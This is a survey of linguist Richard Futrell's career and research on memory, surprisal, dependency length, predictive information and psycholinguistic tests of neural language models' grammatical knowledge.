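# Richard Futrell: career and research from MIT to UC Irvine

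## Stanford and MIT, 2006 to 2018: memory limits and word order

Richard Futrell is a language scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and prediction, to explain why human languages are structured as they are. His profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, also lists natural language processing and AI interpretability among his interests. His work matters to debates about AI because he considers predicting the next word from the words so far central to human comprehension, and a language model (LM), a system that assigns probabilities to words given their context, does the same thing.

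### Education and early work

Futrell earned a BA in linguistics at Stanford in 2010 and an MA there in 2012. Prediction was an early theme of Futrell's research. The earliest conference poster on Futrell's curriculum vitae, from 2008, argued that extra complementizers (words like "that" in "she said that it rained") make syntax more predictable. Futrell's senior thesis, *German Grammatical Gender as a Nominal Protection Device*, won Stanford's Robert M. Golden Award for an outstanding undergraduate thesis. A 2011 poster with the psychologist Michael Ramscar described German gender as a way of managing entropy, the average uncertainty about which noun is coming. An article such as *der* or *die* rules out many nouns before the listener hears the noun itself.

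Futrell spent a year between the two degrees studying Chinese at the Inter-University Program at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He then interned at Wordnik, an online dictionary company, in 2012, and in Apple's Siri Advanced Development Group in 2013 and 2014. He shares a patent on natural language processing with Thomas Gruber, one of Siri's founders. An early biography at the Boston broadcaster WGBH describes him as interested "(so far)" in how the pressure of managing information transfer between speakers shapes languages, an interest he has kept.

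Futrell earned a doctorate in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, in the lab of Edward (Ted) Gibson, who studies how people process sentences. Neurotree, a user-edited academic genealogy, dates the years with Gibson to 2012–2017 and lists Roger Levy as a second mentor from 2016. Both men signed as supervisors of Futrell's thesis, *Memory and Locality in Natural Language* (2017). The department gave Futrell its Angus MacDonald Award for undergraduate teaching in 2016, and a paper on adjectives, written with Melody Dye and others, won the Cognitive Science Society's Marr Prize for best student paper in 2017. After a postdoctoral year in the same department, Futrell moved to UC Irvine. The university's *New faculty feature* (2018) described Futrell's research as explaining variation among languages by efficient communication.

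### Dependency length

In 1998, Gibson had proposed that readers and listeners struggle to connect a word to one far back in the sentence because they have to retrieve the earlier word from memory. This connection, called a dependency, links a head, such as a verb, to a word that modifies or completes it, such as the verb's object. Dependency length is the distance between the two in words.

English lets speakers put the particle "out" in two places, which makes it easy to see what is at stake. "John threw out the trash" has a total dependency length of 6 and "John threw the trash out" has 7, and both sound fine. In 2020, Futrell, Levy and Gibson, in *Dependency locality as an explanatory principle for word order*, also counted the lengths for a longer object:

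| Linked words | John threw **out** the trash sitting in the kitchen | John threw the trash sitting in the kitchen **out** |
|---|---|---|
| John – threw | 1 | 1 |
| threw – out | 1 | 7 |
| threw – trash | 3 | 2 |
| the – trash | 1 | 1 |
| trash – sitting | 1 | 1 |
| sitting – in | 1 | 1 |
| in – kitchen | 2 | 2 |
| the – kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **16** |

Moving "out" to the end shortens the link to "trash" by one word and lengthens the link to "out" by six. Most English speakers find the result awkward.

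If long links between words take effort, speakers should prefer orders that keep them short, and grammars should come to favor such orders too. Versions of this hypothesis, called dependency length minimization, go back about a century. It predicts that in a language like English, where verbs come before their objects, speakers will prefer to put short phrases before long ones. In Japanese, where the verb comes last, it predicts a preference for long before short, which experiments with Japanese speakers have found.

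But most of the evidence had come from a few languages or constructions. In *Large-scale evidence of dependency length minimization in 37 languages*, Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson (2015) tested the idea on corpora from ten language families, mostly newspapers, novels and blogs. Human annotators had marked the dependencies or corrected a parser's output.

To get a baseline for the real sentences, the team scrambled each one 100 times while keeping its dependencies intact. They shuffled the head of the whole sentence together with its direct dependents, then repeated the shuffle inside each dependent's phrase, which kept phrases in one piece. This baseline resembles a language with no word order rules, so it is an unfair comparison for English. For a second baseline, the team therefore gave each type of relation a random weight between −1 and 1 and sorted words by weight around a head fixed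 at 0. Within one scrambling, subjects then come either always before or always after their verbs, and the same is true of objects.

Total dependency length grew more slowly with sentence length in all 37 languages than in the free baseline. For 12-word English sentences, it averaged 20.7, compared with 28.4 for their scrambled versions. The difference was smaller in German, where the averages were 24.0 and 26.6. Compared with the stricter baseline, the effect was significant in every language except Telugu, whose small corpus lacked long sentences. No language reached the theoretical minimum. Head-final languages such as Japanese, Korean and Turkish, which put heads after their dependents, showed less minimization. Futrell suggested that case endings might make long dependencies easier to recover in those languages.

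The article quickly drew criticism from Ferrer-i-Cancho and Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez, in *Liberating language research from dogmas of the 20th century* (2015), and from Liu, Xu and Liang, in a separate response. Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson answered both in the journal *Glottometrics* the same year. They also published a correction in the original journal, adding five references they had left out. One was a 2008 study by Haitao Liu, who had already found short dependencies in 20 languages, so the article's claim to the first large-scale evidence needs qualifying.

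The correction defended a narrower claim to novelty, with some justification. Liu compared real sentences with random trees of the same length. Real sentences could have shorter dependencies than those trees for reasons unrelated to word order, such as speakers splitting complicated ideas into several sentences or dropping pronouns. Holding the dependencies fixed and shuffling only the word order removes that possibility.

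The 2020 article in *Language* widened the sample to 53 languages and used six baselines, which combined intact phrases, consistent head direction and fixed word order in different ways. In every language, dependency length grew more slowly than under any of the baselines. When sentences were compared individually with the fixed-order baseline, however, a significant majority had shorter dependencies than their scrambled average in only 49 of the 53 languages. In Uyghur, Latin and Northern Kurdish, most sentences had longer dependencies than expected by chance. The Latin result may be due to the large amount of metrical poetry in the corpus.

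Futrell and colleagues tried to separate grammar from usage. A short dependency could reflect a rule of the language or the speaker's choice among orders the rules allow. For each language they built a statistical model of how heads and their immediate dependents are ordered in the corpus, then used it to generate plausible alternative orders. "From the AP comes this story", for example, would usually become "This story comes from the AP". The alternatives had shorter dependencies than random scramblings, which suggests that grammar favors short dependencies. Dependencies were even shorter in the sentences people actually produced, which suggests that speakers also tend to choose orders that shorten them.

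The second inference is weaker than the first. The model captures only constraints between a head and its direct dependents, so some of what looks like choice may be grammar that the model missed. English speakers rated its reorderings 3.8 out of 5 for acceptability on average, compared with 4.8 for the original sentences.

The article also quantified the weaker tendency of head-final languages to keep linked words close together. In Korean, where 88 percent of dependencies are head-final, the average dependency in a 20-word sentence spans 2.84 words, compared with 1.93 in Arabic, where 10 percent are head-final. The authors discussed several explanations, including case endings and a habit of mentioning familiar things first, but left the question open. In *Dependency length minimization and its limits*, Jing, Blasi and Bickel (2021) thought it unclear how far speakers observe locality when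 a language is head-final or when its verbs and nouns take dependents on different sides. They raised the possibility that a separate constraint on mixing such orders plays a part.

At MIT, Futrell also worked on a bitter dispute in linguistics over whether every language has recursion, the embedding of a phrase inside another of the same kind. In *A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã*, Futrell, Stearns and colleagues (2016) analyzed recorded speech from an Amazonian language that the linguist Daniel Everett, a co-author, had described as lacking recursion. They found no unambiguous recursive embedding of sentences or noun phrases, but they did not conclude that the supposed universal was false, because other analyses of the same corpus remained plausible.

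### From surprisal to lossy-context surprisal

Counting the words between heads and dependents describes a preference for short distances but doesn't explain why longer distances would be harder to process. Futrell developed an explanation with Levy that starts from a theory in which distance plays no role.

Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Levy developed in 2008, holds that the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

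S(w | c) = −log₂ p(w | c)

Here w is the word and c is the context before it. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The probabilities can come from any language model, which is one reason psycholinguists became interested in them early. Nathaniel Smith and Levy found in 2013 that reading time follows the logarithm of probability across six orders of magnitude, which supports the theory.

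However, it fails where memory matters. In the earlier example, "John threw the trash sitting in the kitchen out", each word added before "out" narrows down how the sentence can continue, so "out" becomes more probable and should become easier, but people find it harder.

Structural forgetting is a stranger failure, in which people accept a sentence that is missing a verb. English speakers rate "The apartment that the maid who the cleaning service sent over was well-decorated" at least as acceptable as the version with "cleaned" after "sent over", even though the first is ungrammatical because "the maid" has no verb. German readers did not show this illusion with word-for-word equivalents. Neither a fixed limit on memory nor surprisal computed from a perfect record of the sentence can explain the difference.

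*Noisy-context surprisal as a human sentence processing cost model* (Futrell and Levy, 2017) proposed a way to combine the two kinds of theory. *Lossy-Context Surprisal* (Futrell, Gibson and Levy, 2020) gave the full version in *Cognitive Science*. In slides for a later seminar, Futrell (2023) summarized the proposal as replacing the context with the listener's memory of it when computing a word's surprisal.

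In detail, the exact context c leaves behind a memory r that has lost some of the information. The listener knows the statistics of the language but can consult only r. To predict the next word, an ideal listener first works out which contexts could have produced that memory, using Bayes' rule, and then averages the predictions those contexts support:

p(w | r) = Σ p(c′ | r) · p(w | c′), where p(c′ | r) ∝ p(r | c′) · p(c′)

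The sum runs over every candidate context c′. Because the same context can leave different memories on different occasions, the predicted difficulty D is an average over them:

D(w | c) ∝ E[−log₂ p(w | r)]

With perfect memory the formula collapses back into ordinary surprisal. With no memory at all, difficulty depends only on how common the word is.

Structural forgetting results from the term p(c′). A listener whose memory of a sentence is incomplete fills the gaps with whatever is common in the language, so rare structures are the most likely to be forgotten. Futrell and colleagues showed this with a miniature grammar in which memory deletes each earlier word with a fixed probability. Their "English" and "German" differed only in the share of relative clauses that end in a verb, which was 20 percent for English and 100 percent for German. With identical memory for both, the model preferred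 the ungrammatical ending in English and the grammatical one in German. It also predicts that German speakers should start forgetting verbs when the nesting gets deep enough.

A toy grammar supports only limited conclusions. The researcher has a good deal of freedom in choosing how memory loses information, but memory of a word cannot improve over time unless later words supply new clues. This version also does not explain why people drop the middle verb most easily.

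### Information locality

The awkward final "out" requires one more assumption, that memory is more likely to have lost a word the further back it lies. It also requires a measure of how much one word helps to predict another. Pointwise mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one word lowers the surprisal of the other:

pmi(w; v) = log₂ [p(w | v) / p(w)]

Its average over all pairs is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If earlier words contribute independently to the prediction, the difficulty of a word comes out approximately as

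D(w) ≈ S(w) − Σ [1 − e(d)] · pmi(w; v_d)

where S(w) is the word's surprisal without any context, v_d is the word d places back, and e(d) is the probability that memory has lost it. Every earlier word offers a discount, and distance erodes it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "threw" lowers the surprisal of "out" by 4 bits. If memory loses "threw" 10 percent of the time when the two words are adjacent, the expected reduction is 3.6 bits. If memory loses it 60 percent of the time when it is seven places back, the expected reduction is only 1.6 bits, and "out" becomes 2 bits harder to process.

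Under the resulting principle, which Futrell calls information locality, words that strongly predict each other should stand close together. In a 2019 conference paper, Futrell argued that this principle subsumes dependency length minimization, which follows as a special case if grammatically linked words are the ones that predict each other best. Information locality also allows some dependencies to matter more than others and implies weaker effects between words with no direct grammatical link.

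The derivation also helps with a long-standing problem for memory theories, which is that extra words before a verb sometimes make the verb easier to process, as in German clauses that end in a verb. Under information locality, this can happen when the added words predict the verb well enough to make up for what memory loses about the earlier words. If the added word is more predictive than the word it pushes back, the theory never predicts a slowdown.

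Word order supports the principle better than reading times do. In 56 languages, mutual information between words generally fell as the distance between them grew, and grammatically linked pairs had more of it than other pairs at the same distance. The test is coarse because the team had to use parts of speech, since reliable estimates for individual words need far more text.

Controlled reading experiments find slowdowns at long dependencies, but studies of ordinary text often don't. One Hindi experiment found the slowdown only where the context weakly predicted the verb, which seems to be the opposite of what information locality implies. Futrell and colleagues suggested that differences in mutual information might explain some of the inconsistency, and acknowledged that testing this would require large experiments.

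The theory also applies to recurrent neural networks, the kind of language model on which Futrell and Levy were running grammar experiments by 2018. These networks process one word at a time and carry forward an internal state instead of the full text. That state is a lossy memory as the theory's equations define it, so Futrell and colleagues treated the networks' surprisals as a special case of their theory. They thought the theory could explain why the networks reproduce human patterns such as structural forgetting.

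## UC Irvine from 2018: deriving the structure of language from limits on prediction

Futrell joined Irvine's Department of Language Science as an assistant professor in 2018, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. He became the department's director of graduate studies in 2021 and an associate professor in 2022, the rank listed on his September 2024 curriculum vitae. The School of Social Sciences gave him its Outstanding Teaching Award in 2019 and 2021, and he also received a campus award for digital learning in 2021.

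By 2024 Futrell was advising eight doctoral students, three of them jointly with his colleagues Gregory Scontras and Lisa Pearl. Several took up the questions about memory and efficiency that he had brought from MIT. Weijie Xu, profiled in UC Irvine's *Xu named Outstanding Scholar award recipient in social sciences* (2025), chose to write a dissertation on how people understand complex sentences with so little working memory. Yanting Li studies the word choices of monolingual and bilingual speakers, and Charles Torres studies the pressures that shape language change. With Jiaxuan Li, Futrell split surprisal into two parts to match two brain responses to words, the N400 and the P600. She has since gone into AI and is profiled in UC Irvine's *Learning how the mind makes meaning* (2026).

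### Work with Michael Hahn

Futrell's most sustained collaboration of these years has been with Michael Hahn, who was a Stanford graduate student when they began and is now a professor of computational linguistics at Saarland University in Germany. UC Irvine announced their first major result, obtained with the Stanford linguist Dan Jurafsky, in *Is human language efficient?* (2020).

That paper, *Universals of word order reflect optimization of grammars for efficient communication*, dealt with correlations that Joseph Greenberg described in the 1960s. Languages that put verbs before objects, for example, also tend to put prepositions before nouns. Using corpora of 51 languages, the team searched by computer for ordering rules that made sentences easy to predict and interpret. The resulting rules showed a large share of Greenberg's correlations.

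In 2021 Hahn, Judith Degen and Futrell studied the role of memory in prediction. A listener who remembers more of the preceding context can predict the next word better, so every language has a curve that gives the lowest average surprisal for each amount of memory. In most of the 54 languages they examined, the real word order allowed a better tradeoff between memory and surprisal than artificial reorderings of the same sentences. The real order of prefixes and suffixes in Japanese and Sesotho also allowed a better tradeoff than artificial orders.

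In 2022, Futrell worked with Levy and Gibson on a revised model of lossy-context surprisal. In the new model, memory can hold only a few words and keeps those most useful for prediction, whereas the earlier model lost words at a fixed rate. The new model predicted that deeply nested sentences would be easier to finish when they open with a noun like "fact", which often introduces a "that" clause, than with one like "report", which seldom does. Reading experiments in English confirmed this.

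### Why languages have words

All these studies took the existence of words as given and examined their order. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, November 2025), Futrell and Hahn asked why utterances break into words and phrases at all.

Take a picture of a cat with a dog. English describes it as "a cat with a dog", and the pieces of the phrase match pieces of the picture. This property is systematicity. If a meaning has parts m₁ and m₂, its expression L is a combination of the expressions for the parts:

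L(m₁ × m₂) = L(m₁) · L(m₂)

The equation doesn't specify how to divide the meaning or how to combine the strings. A language could have a word "gol" for a cat's head together with a dog's head, and a word "nar" for the two bodies. "A gol with a nar" would be systematic, but it would lack naturalness, because people don't divide the world that way. Another language could use the English words but interleave their letters, so that "a cat with a dog" became "waitacdahogt". This language would lack locality, because it wouldn't keep related parts of a string together. A third could use a single word, "vek", for the whole scene. Such holistic codes matter because the codes that compress messages best usually have no systematic structure either.

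Futrell and Hahn proposed that all three properties follow from one pressure, which is to keep predictive information low. Also called excess entropy, this is the mutual information between the past and the future of a sequence, or how much a predictor has to know about what came before in order to predict what comes next as well as possible. One way to calculate it is

E = Σ (hₙ − h), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

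Here hₙ is the average uncertainty about a symbol given the n − 1 symbols before it. As n grows, hₙ falls toward h, the uncertainty that remains no matter how much context is available. The sum is small when a short context is nearly as useful as a long one for predicting the next symbol.

A sequence can be unpredictable and still have low predictive information. In a series of fair coin flips, every hₙ is 1 bit and so is h, which makes E zero, because earlier flips don't help predict later ones. In the endless sequence "abababab", uncertainty is 1 bit without context and zero once the previous letter is known, so E is 1 bit.

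### Three coins

The simplest simulation in the paper uses languages whose only subject is the outcome of three independent coin flips. The coins are weighted to land heads about 67, 72 and 77 percent of the time. Each of the eight outcomes gets its own three-letter string:

| Outcome | Systematic code | Holistic code |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads, heads | aaa | aaa |
| heads, heads, tails | aab | bbb |
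| heads, tails, heads | aba | bab |
| heads, tails, tails | abb | abb |
| tails, heads, heads | baa | aba |
| tails, heads, tails | bab | baa |
| tails, tails, heads | bba | bba |
| tails, tails, tails | bbb | aab |

In the systematic code, each letter represents one coin. The coins are independent, so no letter helps to predict another. In the holistic code, the letters depend on each other. After "aa" the third letter is usually "a", but after "ba" it is usually "b", so a predictor has to remember the first letter.

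The systematic code has 2 bits of predictive information and the holistic one about 2.17. In both codes, 2 bits come from the message format rather than the coins. The simulation strings messages together with a boundary mark after each, so prediction requires keeping track of which of four positions comes next, which takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The holistic code's other 0.17 bits come from dependence between letters. Futrell and Hahn checked all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight strings to the eight outcomes, and only systematic codes reached the minimum.

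Saarland University's *Natural language is more complex than it strictly needs to be* (2025) loosely presented the work as an answer to why people don't speak in ones and zeros like a computer. Both codes in the table are binary and equally long, but they differ in how they assign strings to meanings. Hahn also spoke there of the number of bits the brain has to process, but the study measured only texts and simulated codes.

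### Fused meanings and neighboring words

The word "cat" has no parts that mean "furry" or "four-legged", which is puzzling if systematic codes are best. On this theory, it lacks them because these features nearly always occur together.

Futrell and Hahn showed this by correlating the second and third coins, so that they tend to land the same way. In one example the two coins share 0.18 bits of mutual information. In a code with one letter per coin, the second letter then helps to predict the third. A better code keeps the second letter for the second coin but uses the third letter to mark whether the two coins match. This reduces the mutual information between the two letters to about 0.02 bits. The third letter means nothing by itself, so the pair works as a single unanalyzable word. Separate letters remain best when the coins are only slightly correlated, and fusing two unrelated coins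 is much worse.

The word "cats" is a real example of both principles. The stem "cat" expresses the many correlated properties of a cat together, while a separate ending expresses number, which is largely unrelated to them.

Related parts also need to be close together. For strings of three letters, a proof in the paper's supplement shows that reordering the letters affects predictive information only through the mutual information between the first and the last. Predictive information is therefore lowest when the two least related letters are at the ends. In longer strings, any information that a group of letters shares adds to predictive information in proportion to the distance the group spans. This extends information locality from pairs of words to groups of any size.

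Simulations supported this. When Futrell and Hahn rearranged the letters of two four-letter words in every possible way, the orders with the lowest values kept each word in one piece. Some interleaved orders still had lower values than some intact ones, which is compatible with languages like Arabic, where vowel patterns are interleaved with consonant roots. With six features correlated in nested groups, the best orders kept each group together inside the larger one, much as "the big dog" forms a phrase inside a sentence.

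### Tests on real languages

The paper then compared real languages with altered versions of themselves, at several levels.

To study sound patterns, Futrell and Hahn took vocabulary lists from 61 languages and shuffled the sounds within each word. They swapped only sounds made in a similar manner, to keep the results roughly pronounceable. "Fasted", for instance, might become "sefdat". The real words had lower predictive information than the shuffled ones in all 61 languages. In English, the real words had 8.10 bits and the shuffled words had 9.77.

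For morphology, the structure of words, the team used noun endings in Arabic, Finnish, Hungarian, Latin and Turkish, weighted by how often each combination of features such as case and number occurs. For one baseline, they scrambled the letters of every form in the same way, which destroys locality. For another, they kept the forms but shuffled their meanings, so that the Hungarian form for "toward the people" might mean just "person". In a stricter version, they shuffled meanings only among forms of equal length. They drew 10,000 samples for each baseline.

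Real forms did better than most samples in every language, but more clearly in some than in others. In Hungarian, fewer than one in a thousand samples did better than the real system. In Latin, about 13 percent of the shuffled meanings did, and 11 percent under the stricter baseline, so the Latin result could easily be due to chance. Of the languages studied, Latin most often packs several features into one ending, so the theory would predict a weak effect there.

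In syntax, adjective–noun pairs from 12 languages had lower predictive information than a large majority of versions with scrambled letters or reassigned meanings. A separate test compared orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun, as in "the three cute cats". An order and its mirror image have the same predictive information, so the 24 possible orders form 12 pairs. Pairs with lower predictive information were more common among the world's languages, with a correlation of −0.69. The calculation used frequencies from German noun phrases, but several alternative estimates gave the same trend.

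The evidence on word meaning is more limited because it comes only from English. Futrell and Hahn used ratings of how strongly words involve each sense and body part. As the theory predicts, these features were highly correlated with one another within nouns but only weakly correlated with whether the noun was singular or plural. In verb–object pairs, features were more closely correlated within each word than between the two words. The correlations with number and between words served as the baseline, rather than a scrambled language.

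### What the comparisons leave open

Most of these baselines are random, so the comparisons show that languages do better than random alternatives, but not that they are close to the best possible. The comparisons also don't show why languages have low predictive information. Languages that became systematic for some unrelated reason would have it too. Futrell and Hahn acknowledged that they had not explained how languages come to be this way, but suggested that speakers might settle on efficient conventions in conversation, or that learners with limited memory might reshape what they hear.

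In the main rival account, which also starts from learners, Simon Kirby and others argue that language is systematic because people have to talk about things they have never heard described. Someone who knows "blue square" and "green circle" can produce "green square" only if the words have separate meanings. In a holistic language, where they don't, the speaker couldn't work out the new phrase, and irregular forms would tend to disappear as each generation learned from the last.

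Futrell and Hahn granted that this explains systematicity in the abstract, but objected that it does not explain why people generalize over cats and dogs instead of gols and nars, or why words stay in one piece. Earlier models derived those properties from an inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some generalizations over others. Futrell and Hahn's account, based on predictive information, replaces that preference with the statistics of what people talk about.

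This is a gain in generality, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. As Futrell and Hahn noted, a learner who struggles with long-range dependencies will in effect be biased toward languages with low predictive information. The bottleneck could therefore produce the bias that the learning account requires. An experiment that changed learners' memory limits and tracked the languages they produced would test this better than further corpus comparisons.

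Some features of language also fit the theory poorly. Questions like "What did you say that she bought?" link "what" to a distant position after "bought", which should raise predictive information. Because predictive information is the same whether a sequence runs forward or backward, it cannot explain why speakers tend to mention frequent, familiar and living things first. The paper also covered only unambiguous codes and single utterances.

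### Choosing the next word

Futrell's work on language production offers an explanation for that last pattern. In *Information-theoretic principles in incremental language production*, published in *PNAS* in 2023, he modeled speaking as a series of choices made with a limited capacity for control. Habit makes some words likely in a given context c whatever the speaker wants to say. Steering toward a particular word w to serve a goal g has a cost in bits:

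cost = log₂ [p(w | g, c) / p(w | c)]

Choosing a word with certainty takes 1 bit of information if the speaker would say it out of habit half the time, and 10 bits if the speaker would say it out of habit once in 1,024 times. A speaker who can't process enough information in time to choose the ideal word tends to say something that requires less information first. The model reproduced several known patterns, including interference between words with similar meanings, a preference for starting with words that come to mind easily, and pauses filled with "um".

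A companion paper won the Cognitive Science Society's 2023 award for computational modeling of language. It applied the theory to the optional "that" in English relative clauses and to Mandarin classifiers, the words that stand between a number and a noun. Mandarin speakers can use a classifier specific to the noun or the all-purpose *ge*, which is convenient when they have not yet chosen the noun. The newer account emphasizes the speaker's difficulty in planning ahead, rather than predictability, which Futrell's 2008 poster on "that" had emphasized.

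### Here, there and this

The same kind of tradeoff appears in how languages divide up space. In *An information-theoretic approach to the typology of spatial demonstratives* (2023), Sihan Chen of MIT, Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who had also worked with Futrell on the 37-language study, examined words like "here" and "there" in more than 200 languages. They distinguished three distances from the speaker and three relations: being at a place, going to it and coming from it. English once had a separate word for each relation ("here", "hither" and "hence"), but now uses "here" for both location and destination.

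There are more than 21,000 ways to group the nine resulting meanings into words. A system with more words is more informative but more complex, and the systems of real languages lay close to the best available compromise. This result depends on assumptions about how often speakers need each meaning and how much it matters to confuse one with another. Chen and colleagues found that the assumptions that worked best agreed with independent research on spatial cognition.

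Chen, Futrell and Mahowald later joined Michael Ramscar, Futrell's collaborator on German gender, in a study of personal names published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. According to AlphaGalileo's *What's in a name?*, East Asian and Western names carry the same amount of information when each culture's name order is kept and the name that comes first is cut to an initial while the last is given in full. In Chinese, the family name comes first, so the Western habit of abbreviating given names shortens the name that should be kept in full.

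A $200,000 grant from the National Science Foundation funds further spatial work from August 2025 to July 2028. Futrell's team will run experiments with speakers of several languages and build computer models of how they choose words like "this" and "there". In UC Irvine's *Bridging the communication gap between humans and AI* (2025), Futrell said that talking about space is effortless for people but still hard for AI systems, and that robots sharing human spaces will need to get such words right.

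## Testing what neural networks know about grammar, 2018 to 2024

In 2018, Futrell also began studying how language models arrive at their probabilities, which doesn't matter for surprisal theory. He worked mainly with Levy and with Ethan Wilcox, then in Harvard's linguistics department. Training a network to predict the next word produces millions of numerical weights, and researchers can't tell from reading them whether the network has learned grammar or only common sequences of words.

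Psycholinguists can't inspect a reader's grammar, so they write sentences that differ in one grammatical respect and time how long people spend on a critical word. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to neural networks, using surprisal in place of reading time. The paper extended a 2016 study in which Tal Linzen and colleagues tested whether networks predict "was" rather than "were" after phrases like "The key to the cabinets".

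### Garden-path sentences

Many readers have trouble with "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet." They take "brought" as the main verb and then cannot fit "tripped" into the sentence. The sentence is grammatical and means that the woman who was brought the sandwich tripped on the carpet. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers toward the wrong structure.

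Adding "who was" before "brought" removes the ambiguity, so a network that keeps track of structure should give "tripped" a lower surprisal in the longer version. Replacing "brought" with "given" should also lower the surprisal, because "given" can't be a main verb by itself. If the network has learned this, leaving out "who was" should raise the surprisal less with "given" than with "brought".

In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019), Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues ran this test on four networks with 29 sets of sentences. Three were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design common at the time. The largest came from Google and was trained on about 800 million words, the second on 90 million words of Wikipedia, and the smallest on 1 million words. The fourth, a recurrent neural network grammar, was trained on the same 1 million words as the smallest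 LSTM, along with their syntactic trees.

Leaving out "who was" raised the surprisal of the main verb by 3.6 bits in the Wikipedia network, making the verb about 12 times less probable. The increase was 2.8 bits in the grammar network, 1.9 in Google's and 0.3 in the smallest.

The paper included two other tests. One used subordinate clauses such as "As the doctor studied the textbook", which need a main clause after them. The other used garden-path sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle", where "the vet" first looks like the object of "scratched" unless a comma separates them. The same sentence with "struggled" in place of "scratched" should not mislead readers, because "struggled" takes no object.

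| Test | Google, 800 million words | Wikipedia, 90 million | Grammar network, 1 million with trees | Small LSTM, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main clause more likely after "As the doctor…" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Penalty if the sentence ends without one | no | yes | yes | no |
| Garden path at "took off" without the comma | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weaker garden path with "struggled" | yes | yes | no | no |
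| Garden path at "tripped" without "who was" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weaker garden path with "given" | yes | yes | yes | no |

The grammar network did better than the small LSTM trained on the same million words, so syntactic trees partly made up for the lack of text. Only the two networks trained on far more text learned which verbs take objects. But more text didn't guarantee success, since Google's network failed a test that the Wikipedia network passed.

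The networks also differed from people. In the three stronger networks, the garden-path effect weakened with "given" but did not disappear, even though that verb form rules out the wrong reading. People find a garden path harder the longer the ambiguity lasts, but in the Wikipedia network the effect shrank as the ambiguity grew longer. The 2018 preprint had reported that none of its networks learned where English allows reflexive pronouns such as "himself" or negative polarity items such as "ever".

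### Gaps and islands

In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the word "what" is a filler, and the empty position after "devoured", where listeners understand it, is a gap. To learn this filler–gap dependency, a network has to generalize about a word that isn't there. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested it with four versions of each sentence. Asterisks mark the ungrammatical ones:

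| | Object present | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **that** | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | *I know that the lion devoured at sunrise |
| **what** | *I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise |

If a network has learned the dependency, "what" should raise surprisal when the object is present and lower it when there is a gap. The measure combines the two effects:

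[S(what, object) − S(that, object)] − [S(what, gap) − S(that, gap)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "what" adds 1 bit in the first case and removes 3 bits in the second. The result is 1 − (−3) = 4 bits. A result of zero would mean the filler had no bearing on the gap. Because the measure compares differences, it cancels out the effect of how common each word is.

The Google and Wikipedia networks both showed the effect for gaps in subject, object and prepositional positions. Adding up to 12 words between the filler and the gap barely weakened it. A simpler model that predicts each word from the few before it scored exactly zero.

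The harder test involved islands, which are phrases that block a link between a filler outside and a gap inside. "I know what Alex said that your friend devoured at the party" is fine, but replacing "that" with "whether" makes it unacceptable. Linguists have often used such constraints to argue that children need a great deal of innate knowledge to learn a language. If the networks had learned these constraints, the filler should have less effect inside an island.

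The drop appeared for most of the islands tested. Both networks showed it for gaps inside clauses starting with words like "after", and seven of eight comparisons showed it for gaps inside relative clauses. Google's network also learned the "whether" island, but the Wikipedia network only partly learned it. Neither learned the subject island, a constraint that rules out sentences like "I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction".

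A smaller effect could also mean that a network loses track of everything inside a complicated phrase. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019), by Wilcox, Levy and Futrell, tested this with expectations about gender. Some of these carried over into islands, so the blocking was at least partly specific to fillers and gaps. The paper also reported positive results for two more kinds of island, though one was only gradual, but the networks failed on subjects that are whole clauses.

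Wilcox, Futrell and Levy presented this work to theoretical linguists in *Linguistic Inquiry* in 2023. They argued that if a learner with no built-in grammar learns island constraints from text, the constraints are weaker evidence for innate grammar in children. The amount of text the learner needs therefore matters. Google's network was trained on far more words than a child hears, but the Wikipedia network was trained on 90 million, close to one common estimate of a child's input, about 100 million.

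These experiments are now dated because transformers have replaced LSTMs as the standard design and later researchers have made the tests stricter. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) required a network to pass both halves of the measure separately, so a strong effect at gaps couldn't hide the lack of one at filled positions.

Causal interventions can show whether a network handles questions and other filler–gap constructions by the same means, which surprisal can't. The researcher changes the network's internal state and observes how its predictions change. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) took the mechanism that a model had learned for one construction, such as an embedded question, and inserted it into another, such as a cleft ("It was the gazelle that the lion devoured"). The transfer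 worked across a range of constructions.

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes 2025 evidence of a representation shared by seven constructions in Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Frequent constructions such as questions contributed more to the shared representation than rare ones. Transfer between two sentences was stronger when both were about animate things or both were about inanimate things, so the representation is not purely grammatical.

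### Subjects and sensitivity

In 2021, Futrell published two papers on more abstract properties of networks. In one, he worked with Papadimitriou, Ethan Chi and Mahowald to study multilingual BERT, a Google model trained on about 100 languages. Languages differ in what they treat as a subject. English uses "she" in both "she arrived" and "she saw him", but in ergative languages such as Basque, the word for the one who arrives has the same case as the word for the one who is seen. The team trained classifiers to tell subjects from objects using the model's internal representations of sentences with both, then applied them to sentences like "she arrived". The classifiers' answers depended on whether the language they were trained on was ergative, which no single training sentence shows.

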